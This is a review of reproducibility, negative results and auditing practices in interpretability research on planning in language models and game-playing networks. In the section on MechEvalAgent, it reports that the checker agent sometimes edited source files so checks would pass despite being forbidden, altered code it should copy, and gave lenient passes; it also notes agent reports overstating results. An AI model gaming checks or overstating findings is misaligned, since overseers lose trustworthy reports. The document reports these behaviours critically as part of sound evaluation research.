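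An average over ordinary text can't exclude planning in special cases. If preparing a rhyme reduced the error by 2 at one token in every thousand, the average would change by only 0.002. The small gap is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 seldom benefits much from preparing for later tokens, but it is almost no evidence about poems. A large gap wouldn't prove planning either, because a model can store useful information for later without representing any future word.

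Two years later, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and measured an error of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for normal ones. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, and they conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching but simple grammar does not. The two studies differ in their texts and models, and in what they block. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that attention uses to pass on information from earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking that as well, which makes it harder for a myopic model to use context at all and could account for part of the larger gap.

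Their analysis of Gemma 2 2B supports the breadcrumbs explanation instead. They removed many features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the predictions for later tokens compared with the next one. They also trained a simple probe to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The features that mattered most for later tokens tended to contribute less to this probe than the others did. This suggests that probes can predict future words mostly because of features the model already uses to predict the next token, so a successful probe is weak evidence of planning.

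### Mixed results by task

Whether a model appears to plan can depend on the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires evidence that the model encodes a future token and that this encoding influences the tokens before it. By that standard, Gemma 2 2B plans in some programming tasks and improvises in others, with no clear pattern. It also improvised on a poem of the kind that Haiku had planned, which agrees with Jacopin's later result for Gemma. In some programming tasks Gemma planned towards a wrong answer, so a wrong output does not prove that the model didn't plan.

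*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's early computations carry about later tokens. When models generated strings from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, it extended much further ahead. A researcher who had tested only the grammar task, which requires little lookahead, might have concluded that such models hardly look ahead.

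Results can also be mixed within one task. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present in a chess puzzle if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Of 5,597 puzzles that the network solved at an intermediate layer and then got wrong, 85.9% met this criterion. In the other 790 or so, look-ahead may be absent or too weak for this test to detect. Publishing that share is more informative than publishing an average effect, which would hide those puzzles.

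### What a record should contain

Jacopin's study is unusually well documented, and it illustrates why each of the following items is useful.

- The prediction, written down before the run, with the outcome that would count against it. Jacopin registered in advance that random features should raise the target word's probability by less than ten times. In two of three cases they raised it by more, because common words had started from tiny probabilities. He reported that the criterion had failed and replaced it with a limit on the probability itself.
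- A positive control and its success rate.
- The number of trials and of independent poems, games or networks, with the resulting upper bound.
- The settings tried, including software versions. A change in software moved one of Jacopin's main probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights.
- The raw outputs. Because he had kept every generated line, Jacopin could recount them under six definitions of success.

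Most of this already exists when an experiment ends, so the extra work is mainly saving it. Jacopin's repository also lets readers recalculate the tables from the stored outputs in minutes, without a GPU.

### Where negative results appear

Several venues now accept checks of published work. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability for 2026, and Jacopin submitted an earlier version of his study there. The workshop's Reproducibility Challenge is for tests of baselines and of how well findings generalise. A 2026 call from NeurIPS covers reproductions and replications, including confirmations of earlier results. EASE, a software engineering conference, has a track for reproducibility and negative results, but the track excludes papers that only report a successful reproduction.

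Calls for submissions about published claims are less suited to a team whose own new idea has failed. The team can report the result on a forum such as LessWrong, in a code repository or in an appendix. Lan and colleagues also mention the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results* and general archives such as Figshare.

Later researchers may not find these records. Lan and colleagues argue that useful criticisms and failed attempts are scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where they are hard to search and may be deleted. They propose a shared platform with a page for each disputed claim, linked to the experiments for and against it. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than citation counts. Wu and colleagues' paper shows that mostly negative work can be influential, since Rofin and colleagues built directly on its method, but it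 had a clear question in its title, which may have made it easier to find. Hanna and Ameisen's animal experiment is in an appendix, and their abstract doesn't mention it, so someone checking the original probing claim could easily miss it.

### Failures caused by the experimenter

One objection is that most failures aren't worth recording because the experimenter may have made a mistake. This does happen. When Jacopin compared two kinds of transcoder on a Llama model, injecting a feature from one kind raised the target word's probability by 0.986, while injecting one from the other kind had almost no effect. The cause was how he had ranked the features. After he corrected the ranking, the second kind raised the probability by 0.87 to 0.92.

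But mistakes also produce false successes. Jacopin's earlier code had reported active rhyme features where there were none, and that is no reason to leave positive results unpublished. How much a failed test should lower a reader's confidence in a claim depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the claim were true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a network plans, and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects real plans 90% of the time, a failure lowers the reader's estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 10%. If it detects them only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 46%.

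The objection is therefore right about a single failure without a positive control, which belongs in a line of an appendix rather than in its own paper. That line is still worth including because weak evidence accumulates. Five independent failures of the weaker test would lower the estimate from 50% to about 30%, but researchers can combine all five only if each team records its result.

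## Audits that rerun the code behind interpretability papers

Someone who has only a paper has to trust that its code ran, did what the text describes and produced the printed numbers. Several teams have tested ways of checking this with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. Their audits cover interpretability research in general, and very few of the projects concern planning, so the failure rates do not apply to planning claims. The kinds of fault they found are still relevant, because planning studies rely on the same probes, patching experiments and notebooks.

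### What MechEvalAgent checks

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a checker built on the coding program Claude Code. They tried it on 30 research outputs, each a written report with its code and data. Ten were published projects by human researchers, including a study of the Leela chess network by Sandmann and colleagues. AI agents produced the other 20. Half of those were attempts to replicate known results, and half investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

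The checker answers a list of yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Does the code follow the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, and do they come with error bars or a statistical test?
- **Reproducibility.** Does each block of code run and compute what the text describes? A fresh session also repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the original figures. A repeated figure passes if it is within 5% of the original.
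- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold on a new model or new data? The checker has up to three tries, and one successful example is enough.

An item passes only if it passes in three separate runs of the checker. Three of the paper's authors also answered the same questions by hand, with one person assigned to each output. They needed 2.2 hours per output on average, and 3.35 hours for a human-written project. The checker took about an hour for human-written projects and usually less than 30 minutes for the others.

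The human experts found 87 failures. The checker found 67 of them and reported 51 more that the experts had missed.

### Faults in human-written and agent-written work

| Project | Written by | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Removing concepts from a language model | People | The code for the reported probe analysis and robustness tests is missing |
| How models track characters' beliefs | People | One notebook lacks its closing brackets and does not open |
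| How a model completes acronyms | Agent | The code scored the circuit on the first 20 examples without saying so; on the full data the score was 0.72, not 0.66 |
| How a model picks the recipient in a sentence about giving | Agent | The report says the results "strongly support" its hypothesis, but the circuit alone scored −4.2% of the full model's score |
| How a model handles unanswerable questions | Agent | Removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts |
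| How a model handles several languages | Agent | A neuron's reported average effect came from a single task |

Only a human expert noticed the last of these faults. The experts missed the acronym fault, which shows why running the code helps. The report looked consistent, and the problem appeared only when the checker followed the stated instructions and got a different score. The new score was better than the reported one, so the agent had gained nothing from the shortcut, but readers could not tell which examples the reported score covered.

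In the cases that Bai and colleagues describe, the human-written projects mostly have missing or broken files, while the agent-written ones tend to include claims that go beyond their results. None of the 20 agent-written outputs passed the check on error bars and statistical tests, compared with six of the ten human-written ones. Overall pass rates were closer, at 78.9% for human-written work and about 75% for agent-written work.

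More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility question, which is less serious than it sounds because there are about ten such questions and a single failure in any of the three runs counts. One question penalises duplicated code, and another blocks that crash, although the research agents often fixed such errors in the next block.

Missing probe code is the most serious fault for planning claims, because without it, outsiders who get a different score can't tell whether the difference comes from the network or from their probe.

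### How much the agreement figures mean

The checker recovered 77% of the failures that the experts found. Bai and colleagues emphasise that it agreed with the experts on more than 80% of answers, but that figure is less informative because most answers are passes. The checklist produces roughly 600 answers over the 30 outputs. If each of the experts' 87 failures is one of those answers, a checker that passed everything would agree with the experts about 85% of the time but recover none of the failures.

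They also tested a version that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked far too many items as failed, probably because they could not confirm that anything worked. This is good evidence that an AI checker needs to run the code, but weak evidence of how well a human expert would judge the same work from the paper alone.

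The 51 additional issues are harder to assess. The experts rated the checker's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the paper. Some of the issues depend on how strictly one reads a question. For example, the checker and the experts agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The per-project averages in the appendix also add up to about 137 issues found only by the checker, and the appendix does not explain why this differs from 51.

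In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the source files so that an item would pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to give a pass when a question was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. Anyone using such a tool on a planning study would need similar precautions, because a checker that repairs code before running it does not test the code as released.

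### When the agent may already know the answer

An audit of this kind usually treats the published result as the standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable that standard is, using six published analyses of circuits in language models. For each analysis, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent proposed a few hypotheses at a time and tested them with patching and other common tools, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

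The agent's descriptions often matched. A simpler system's descriptions often did too, although it received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments. The score covers only the final answer, so the agent gets no credit for testing its hypotheses.

Memorisation of published findings may explain some of the matches. One of the six tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual attention heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the published answer. The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Bai and colleagues' audit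 reached its "strongly support" conclusion on the same task, and they also suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding.

To see whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of its experiments with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed about 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent that only recited the paper would not have shown this drop, so the evidence clearly affected the answers. But the test can't rule out help from memory, because an agent that knows the published answer might still abandon it when the data plainly contradict it.

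Published planning results carry the same risk, because a language model's training data may include the Othello and chess papers. A newly trained network would be a better test, because its layers and heads may differ from the published ones.

### When the published explanation is doubtful

A mismatch doesn't always mean the agent is wrong. The original researchers described one head in a circuit from the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might still behave as described on the original task, but the label is too simple to use as a standard for grading others.

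They also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

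where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions changed. They then scored each proposed grouping of heads by whether heads were closer to their own group than to other groups. The score runs from −1 to 1.

| Grouping | Average score across five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Published by human researchers | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |

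The published groupings score better than random ones, but the lowest score is barely above zero. This supports the suspicion that some human explanations are less tidy than they look. The measure tests only whether heads belong together, so a correct grouping with a wrong description would still score well. It also needs access to the model's weights.

### Sixteen papers attempted from their claims

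In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system, also called Mechanist, only the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, withholding the papers and their code. The system had to design and run its own test of each claim, so this was replication rather than reproduction. Two other systems, Claude Code and AI Scientist, attempted the same claims.

Three human experts and two language models scored every attempt on its design, execution, analysis and use of data. The human experts gave Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four criteria, about 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code. The advantage was smaller in the language models' scores.

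The researchers built Mechanist and wrote the criteria by which it beat its rivals, so they have an interest in this result. They plan to include the titles of the 16 papers and the scoring instructions in a later data release, so a reader of the paper alone can't check the selection. Mechanist draws on a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies when it forms hypotheses. In describing the test, the researchers say that the systems could not open the original papers, but they don't mention removing those papers from the database.

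The scores also measure how well each system conducted its attempts, not how many of the 16 claims held up. So they are evidence that agents can carry out plausible replications, but very little evidence about how reliable the literature is.

Mechanist chose the strength of its interventions on held-out data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength without testing others. This difference matters for planning studies because a single fixed strength can miss most of an effect, as Jacopin's rhyme experiments showed.

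### Assumptions that rerunning the code cannot test

Rerunning a paper's code tests whether its procedure produces the reported numbers, but not whether that procedure supports the conclusion. The first Othello study would very probably have passed such an audit, although its conclusion that the model represents the board nonlinearly depended on the choice of labels.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for this second kind of gap in ten interpretability papers. A claim that one component causes a behaviour depends on what they call identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a measured effect implies that cause. For example, if patching a component changes a model's answer, researchers must assume that the patch did not activate another, usually inactive route before they can conclude that the model normally relies on that component.

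None of the ten papers had a section listing such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers treated a good score on some measure, such as how closely a circuit matches the full model, as if it established the cause, and three did so in part. The other two clearly distinguished a good score from evidence of the cause, and both were studies of how such measures fail.

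The ten papers were not a random sample, and only one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu added a study of 30 papers with two coders, and again report that none had a dedicated section. But the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details, which can't show whether such a section exists, so this result adds almost nothing. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully the assumptions were disclosed.

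The argument doesn't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, give reasons for each, and say what result would count against it. Doing this for planning experiments from earlier sections would produce entries such as these.

| Result | Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the square of a future chess move makes the right move less likely | The network uses a representation of that future move | The patch does not remove other useful information about the square |
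| Injecting a word at the line break changes the rhyme | The model normally plans its rhyme there | The injected word acts through a route that the model also uses unaided |
| Adding a probe's direction sends the Sokoban agent along another route | The direction represents the plan | The change does more than disturb the original route |

Researchers can test some of these assumptions with control interventions, as the chess and Sokoban teams did. An automatic checker could confirm that such controls ran, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

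### Two explanations of the same small network

A dispute about networks that combine permutations shows how a conclusion can be wrong even when the measurements are sound. A permutation is a reordering of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to take two permutations, x and y, and output the single permutation equivalent to applying both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network works with matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation g a matrix ρ(g) such that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations, so ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In their account, the network computes ρ(x)ρ(y) and scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹. The trace is largest when z = xy, because ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹ is then the identity matrix.

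In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that each hidden neuron adds one number for x and one for y, each limited to a few values (−4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in their example). The sets of permutations that share a value are called cosets. A neuron's two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation moves a particular object to a particular position. With five objects and five positions, 25 such tests are enough to identify the answer.

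Lan and colleagues attribute this conflict between peer-reviewed papers to differences in method. Both papers studied the same task and network, so the difference lay in the analysis. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the network's weights and outputs their matrices explained. In one network for five objects, the matrices explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the input and output weights but only 59% of the variation in the outputs. Stander and colleagues measured how close to constant each neuron was within a coset, and tested their account with interventions. Neither set of scores shows which explanation is better.

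Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. In the matrix pattern, a neuron's number for a permutation g has the form aᵀρ(g)b, where a and b are fixed vectors and ρ(g) is the matrix for g. The vector b also belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, so many permutations give the same number, which is the coset pattern. Each earlier team had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

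Wu and colleagues also applied a common test to the explanations. They turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
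4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

A good explanation should give a high minimum in less time than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. On 100 trained networks, trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a minimum of 100%. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average minimum of 50.4%. The minimum was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Many networks in the second group departed from the explanation in specific ways, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks. The coset explanation gave a minimum of zero for every network, though they acknowledge that the program they wrote to represent it may have set the minimum too low.

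The finding most relevant to planning research is that the interventions by Stander and colleagues were repeatable but could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, and the results were in the same direction as before.

Researchers could run a similar check on planning claims by applying the same interventions to a network that had little reason to learn planning, such as a "myopic" language model, whose training did not reward it for preparing later words. If injecting a rhyme at the line break redirected the myopic model's poems as often as it redirects a normally trained model's, the effect would be weak evidence that the normal model plans.

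## Why researchers withhold materials and skip replications, and what has been proposed

AI agents can often rerun a paper's code in an hour or less, but only if someone has released it. Researchers have understandable reasons for withholding materials and for not repeating each other's work. Surveys or counts support some of these reasons, but only researchers' own accounts support the others.

### How often researchers release code and weights

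In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) measured release rates for about 55,000 papers at five large machine learning and computer vision conferences. A language model picked the link in each paper most likely to lead to its code. A program then tried to download the repository, and the language model checked its contents. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

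| Conference | Code, 2021 | Code, 2023 | Code, 2025 | Trained weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 26% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% | 25% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 22% |
| ICML | 31% | 42% | 44% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 49% | 17% |

Across all five conferences in 2025, 47% of papers came with training or test code and 20% with trained weights. Weights matter more for checking claims about learned planning, since the reanalyses of the Othello and chess networks required them. The 20% figure somewhat overstates the shortage, because theoretical papers have no weights to release and many interpretability papers study networks that are already public.

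Counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that code release has stopped increasing, although they report a marked decline at every conference in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with released code fell by about two percentage points at CVPR and NeurIPS and by one at ICLR, and it rose by one at ICML. Only ICCV, which takes place every two years, had a large drop.

A linked repository may also contain no code. Of the 2,999 repositories downloaded for NeurIPS 2025, 391 had neither training nor test code. Some repositories in the study held little more than a short introductory file.

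Many researchers say they are willing to share. Stodden's *The Scientific Method in Practice* surveyed registrants for NeurIPS, then called NIPS. *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* reports that, of the 638 registrants in her survey, 74% were willing to share code after publication and 30% had shared some. That gap depends on what counts as sharing, because about 85% said they had at least some code or data publicly available.

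A good description can partly make up for missing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, where success meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped, although authors of sound papers may also be more willing to help. The Sokoban replication also benefited from the original authors' help, since only the 2019 team could explain that some of its published numbers were misprints.

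### Novelty and credit

Researchers often say they skip replications because conferences want new ideas. Lan and colleagues write that checking other people's work brings little prestige, especially when the check concerns a small part of a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that in their experience even a simple method that beats all existing ones is hard to publish, because reviewers don't find it novel enough. They think this pushes authors towards needlessly complicated methods, which are harder to reproduce.

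All of this evidence is testimony. The follow-up studies of the Othello and chess networks are consistent with it, since each reported something new as well as checking the original result. But the same pattern would appear if researchers simply found plain confirmations dull.

Credit for positive findings is a related incentive. The founder of a new replication group writes in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* that even disciplined researchers have reason to build papers around their successes and bury the limitations. Citations are one way to measure whether this benefits researchers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concluded in 2021 that findings that fail to replicate are cited more than those that replicate. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) revisited their data and reached a different conclusion, so the question is open.

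Authors do seem to face few consequences for errors. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study of AI publications that found a retraction rate of 0.05%, with some papers receiving up to eight times more citations after retraction. The citation figure is less shocking than it looks, because a paper retracted soon after publication would collect most of its citations later anyway.

Researchers would have a selfish reason to release code if doing so raised their papers' citations. In the five-conference study, papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Well-funded groups working on popular topics may release more code and attract more citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found no robust citation advantage for open papers after removing a few heavily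 cited papers on Portuguese language processing.

One journal that answered the survey in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* reported, from its own observation, 15% more citations after one year and 33% more after two. None of this evidence suggests that openness reduces citations, but the size of any benefit is unknown.

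The typical author can also expect little reuse. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often repositories credited earlier ones, and the most-credited 20% received 81.5% of the credits. But a planning study doesn't need many users to benefit. A single reanalysis overturned the claim that the Othello network's representation of the board had no simple linear form.

### Time, computing and storage

Nanda did the core of his Othello analysis in about 20 hours, but he says the write-up took a month of spare time. When writing takes so much longer than the experiment, a researcher whose test failed or only confirmed an earlier result has good reason not to write it up.

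Cleaning up code takes time too. In Stodden's survey, the two largest barriers to sharing were the time needed to prepare materials and intellectual property law. The survey is better evidence than individual testimony, but it is old and relies on self-reported motives. Semmelrock and colleagues also say that pressure to publish quickly leaves too little time to refine code. In astronomy, *Practices in Code Discoverability* (2012) describes scientists who were reluctant to release messy programs and knew that programming did little for their careers.

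Hicsonmez and colleagues don't accept lack of time as an excuse, because messy code may produce unreliable results. They have a point about quality, but it doesn't solve the lack of time.

When a team saves time by leaving details undocumented, the next team can lose much more time working them out. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a planning result for LeWorldModel, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The claim was about how well these predictions support planning in a simple test environment, not about finding a plan in the network's activations. The original team had released its weights and code, but the replicators still had to find and correct four undocumented conventions.

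With those corrections, the released weights succeeded 84% of the time under the repository's protocol and 14% of the time under the protocol in the paper's appendix. A network that the replicators trained themselves reached 94% under the repository's protocol, compared with about 87% in the original paper. The replicators also lost time to their own mistakes: three training runs seemed to have failed because of stored statistics in one layer, and three runs' worth of planning results came from a debugging setup far outside the training data. The original team could have prevented only part of this work, but a short note on the four conventions would have taken very little effort.

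The computing needed depends on what a team wants to check. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used a 2022 laptop to study the public Pythia language models. He analysed 576 saved networks, taking 16 checkpoints from each of nine training runs for each of four model sizes. He measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token and found that this behaviour appeared at around 1,000 training steps across runs and sizes, although the heads' positions varied more. A laptop could not have trained the models themselves, since each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Planning claims that need retraining also require heavy computing, as with the two billion steps for the Sokoban agent.

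Storage is a poor reason for withholding game-playing networks. At four bytes per weight, the Sokoban network takes up about 5 megabytes and the chess network about 440. The chess network also produces 768 activations for each of 64 squares in each of 15 layers, and recording them takes about 3 megabytes per position, or 66 gigabytes for 22,500 puzzles. But researchers don't need to store these activations, because anyone with the weights and the puzzles can recompute them.

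### Fear of competitors and of corrections

Researchers may also keep materials private so that nobody else publishes the next result first. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined machine learning papers and found 45 that used newly collected human labels for training data, of which only five linked to the data. The study suggests that researchers, especially junior ones, may hold data back until they have published as many papers from it as they can, but it did not test this explanation.

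This motive should be weaker for probe labels in games, because a program can generate them from the rules or from the network's own play. It could still apply to a trained network that researchers expect to use in several more papers.

Some researchers fear being corrected. The scientist who wrote *Estimating the prevalence of code sharing in scientific research* (2018) had found significant bugs in his own scripts shortly before submitting papers. He worried that if he shared his code, someone would find a bug serious enough to require a retraction, though he still thought researchers should share code. *Practices in Code Discoverability* reports similar worries among astronomers, but the evidence in both cases is again only testimony.

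The fear is reasonable, because people who examine released code do find faults, as the experts in Bai and colleagues' audit did. Many of those faults would have stayed hidden without the code, so a careful team that releases everything may look worse than a careless team that releases nothing. Reviewers could reduce this unfairness by treating missing materials as a fault too.

A correction doesn't have to damage anyone's reputation. Martin Wattenberg, for example, co-wrote both the original Othello paper and the later one that corrected it by finding a linear representation. But this is one friendly case among established researchers, and a doctoral student with a single paper might have more to lose.

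### Commercial and security reasons

Companies may refuse to release software for legal or security reasons, or to slow down their competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that withholding software to slow competitors gains a company only a little time if the paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the work, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value.

The argument works well for a new training method but less well for a claim about one particular network. Anthropic has described its transcoder method in enough detail for others to build similar tools for open models. Outsiders still can't check its claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, because they would need Haiku's weights as well as a description of the method.

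A common compromise is to release the weights and the code that runs the network, possibly under a restrictive licence, but not the training code. Outsiders could then check many planning claims by applying new probes and interventions, though they couldn't retrain the network. This doesn't suit a company that sells access to the model, because the weights are its product.

Developers also have good security reasons not to release some models. A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has them can train the model further, including to remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) identifies 16 technical challenges in managing the risks of open models. It also calls for openness in research methods and evaluations, much of which a company can share without releasing the weights.

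These concerns apply to the most capable language models but hardly at all to a network that plays Sokoban. They also don't explain why a company would withhold its steering strengths or the full list of poems it tested. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company refuses mainly for safety or for competitive reasons, since the materials are withheld either way.

### Reasons for looser standards

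Lan and colleagues want more auditing, but they think interpretability benefited from starting with few rules, because nobody knew yet which practices were worth requiring. They now favour minimal guidelines that are open to revision.

Nanda tried the interventions in his Othello post on only a few examples. If a rule had required a full benchmark first, his linear result would have come out later or perhaps not at all. Instead, others could read it within months of the original paper, and a systematic test followed the same year. Publishing early was acceptable because he labelled the work as quick and preliminary and released his code. A paper that presents the same kind of evidence as settled should have to meet a higher standard.

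Lan and colleagues warn that checklists can also create false confidence. LeWorldModel had public code, public weights and a written protocol, so it would have done well on most checklists. But none of those items would have revealed how heavily the success rate depended on which of two protocols a reader followed.

Chris Drummond opposes compulsory code release in *Reproducible research: a minority opinion*. As Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise his case, he thinks a code requirement is unnecessary and would make acceptance of papers depend only on narrow technical criteria, and that misconduct does little harm. The point about misconduct matters little for planning research, where the known errors look like honest mistakes, such as a poor choice of labels or activations read from the wrong place. The point about criteria is stronger, because a reviewer with only an hour might confirm that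 a repository exists instead of asking whether black and white were sensible labels.

### The NeurIPS checklist and checks during review

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors have to state whether and how readers can reproduce their main results. The guidelines, reprinted in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), describe releasing code and data as "often one good way" to do this, but authors can instead provide detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, a released checkpoint or any other means that suits the research.

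This flexibility makes sense for a conference that covers everything from theory to robotics, but the options allow different checks of learned-planning claims. Outsiders can train a new network from instructions and probe the original one with a checkpoint, but they can do neither with a hosted model that returns only text. An author could answer "yes" in all three cases. Readers would know which checks they can make if authors answered separate questions about weights, probe data and intervention settings.

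The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 38% in 2021 to 49% in 2025, but it rose slightly more at ICML, so the checklist may have had little to do with the increase. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to look at it. VLDB, a database conference, requires code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a middle option between a checklist and mandatory code submission. Authors would submit the logs their software recorded during training and testing, the model's predictions, and a script that calculates the published score from those predictions. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper, run the script and publish a rating. When the researchers timed five experienced reviewers running scripts, a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour.

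A team studying planning could submit its probe's predictions, the correct labels and the scoring script. A reviewer could then recalculate the probe's score without the network, so the check would also work for closed models. The script would show exactly what counted as a success. For the Haiku poems, it would have shown whether "hare" counted as a match for "rabbit". The check would not detect leakage between training and test data, and a dishonest team could forge the files. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge these limits and hope that a workshop will try the scheme first. CVPR introduced optional log uploads in 2026, but mainly to track how much computing authors use.

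Result-blind review has been proposed as an alternative and would deal more directly with the preference for positive findings. Reviewers first judge a paper without its results or conclusions, then see the full version in a second stage. A well-designed search for planning that found nothing would have the same chance of passing the first stage as one that succeeded. This process suits tests planned in advance, such as repeating the chess interventions on another network, much better than exploratory work, where the method often changes in response to the results.

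### Tracks, challenges and second papers

Reproducibility tracks don't require papers to be novel. Jacopin submitted an earlier version of his rhyme study to the BlackboxNLP track. He says that he reproduced the shape of the original graph on open models but not the mechanism behind it, and an ordinary conference might have had little interest in such a mixed outcome. He leaves open how small a model can be and still show the whole result, including features for the planned word at the line break. The track is new, so it is too early to know whether it will lead more people to attempt replications.

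The 2019 NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge invited independent checks of accepted papers but had limited reach. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, it drew 173 papers, about 12% of the 1,427 the conference accepted that year.

Journals and conferences have tried other rewards. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* awards badges for open code, open data and independent reproductions, and has a track for papers that reimplement and validate its earlier articles. The pattern recognition conference ICPR has offered a badge since 2016, but it assesses only papers it has already accepted, so the badge can't help anyone get published.

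*Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* reports a survey in which 46.2% of journals thought badges were the best reward for authors and 38.5% preferred free access or discounts. These percentages match six and five journals out of 13, so the sample may have been very small. One journal offers a second article to authors who make their work reproducible, though this adds editorial work and delays acceptance. A second article seems more likely than a badge to change behaviour, because employers count publications, but the survey did not compare the two.

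### Paying people to replicate

Second Look Research pays people to repeat experiments in AI safety and interpretability. Its founder explained the plan in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, arguing that volunteers and bounties would not be enough because computing alone can cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication.

The group writes new code from the paper's text and checks whether the results match. It then looks for other weaknesses, such as a badly implemented baseline, an effect limited to one family of models, or a limitation visible in the code but missing from the paper. If the results don't match, the group asks the original authors for feedback and publishes their comment if the two sides still disagree.

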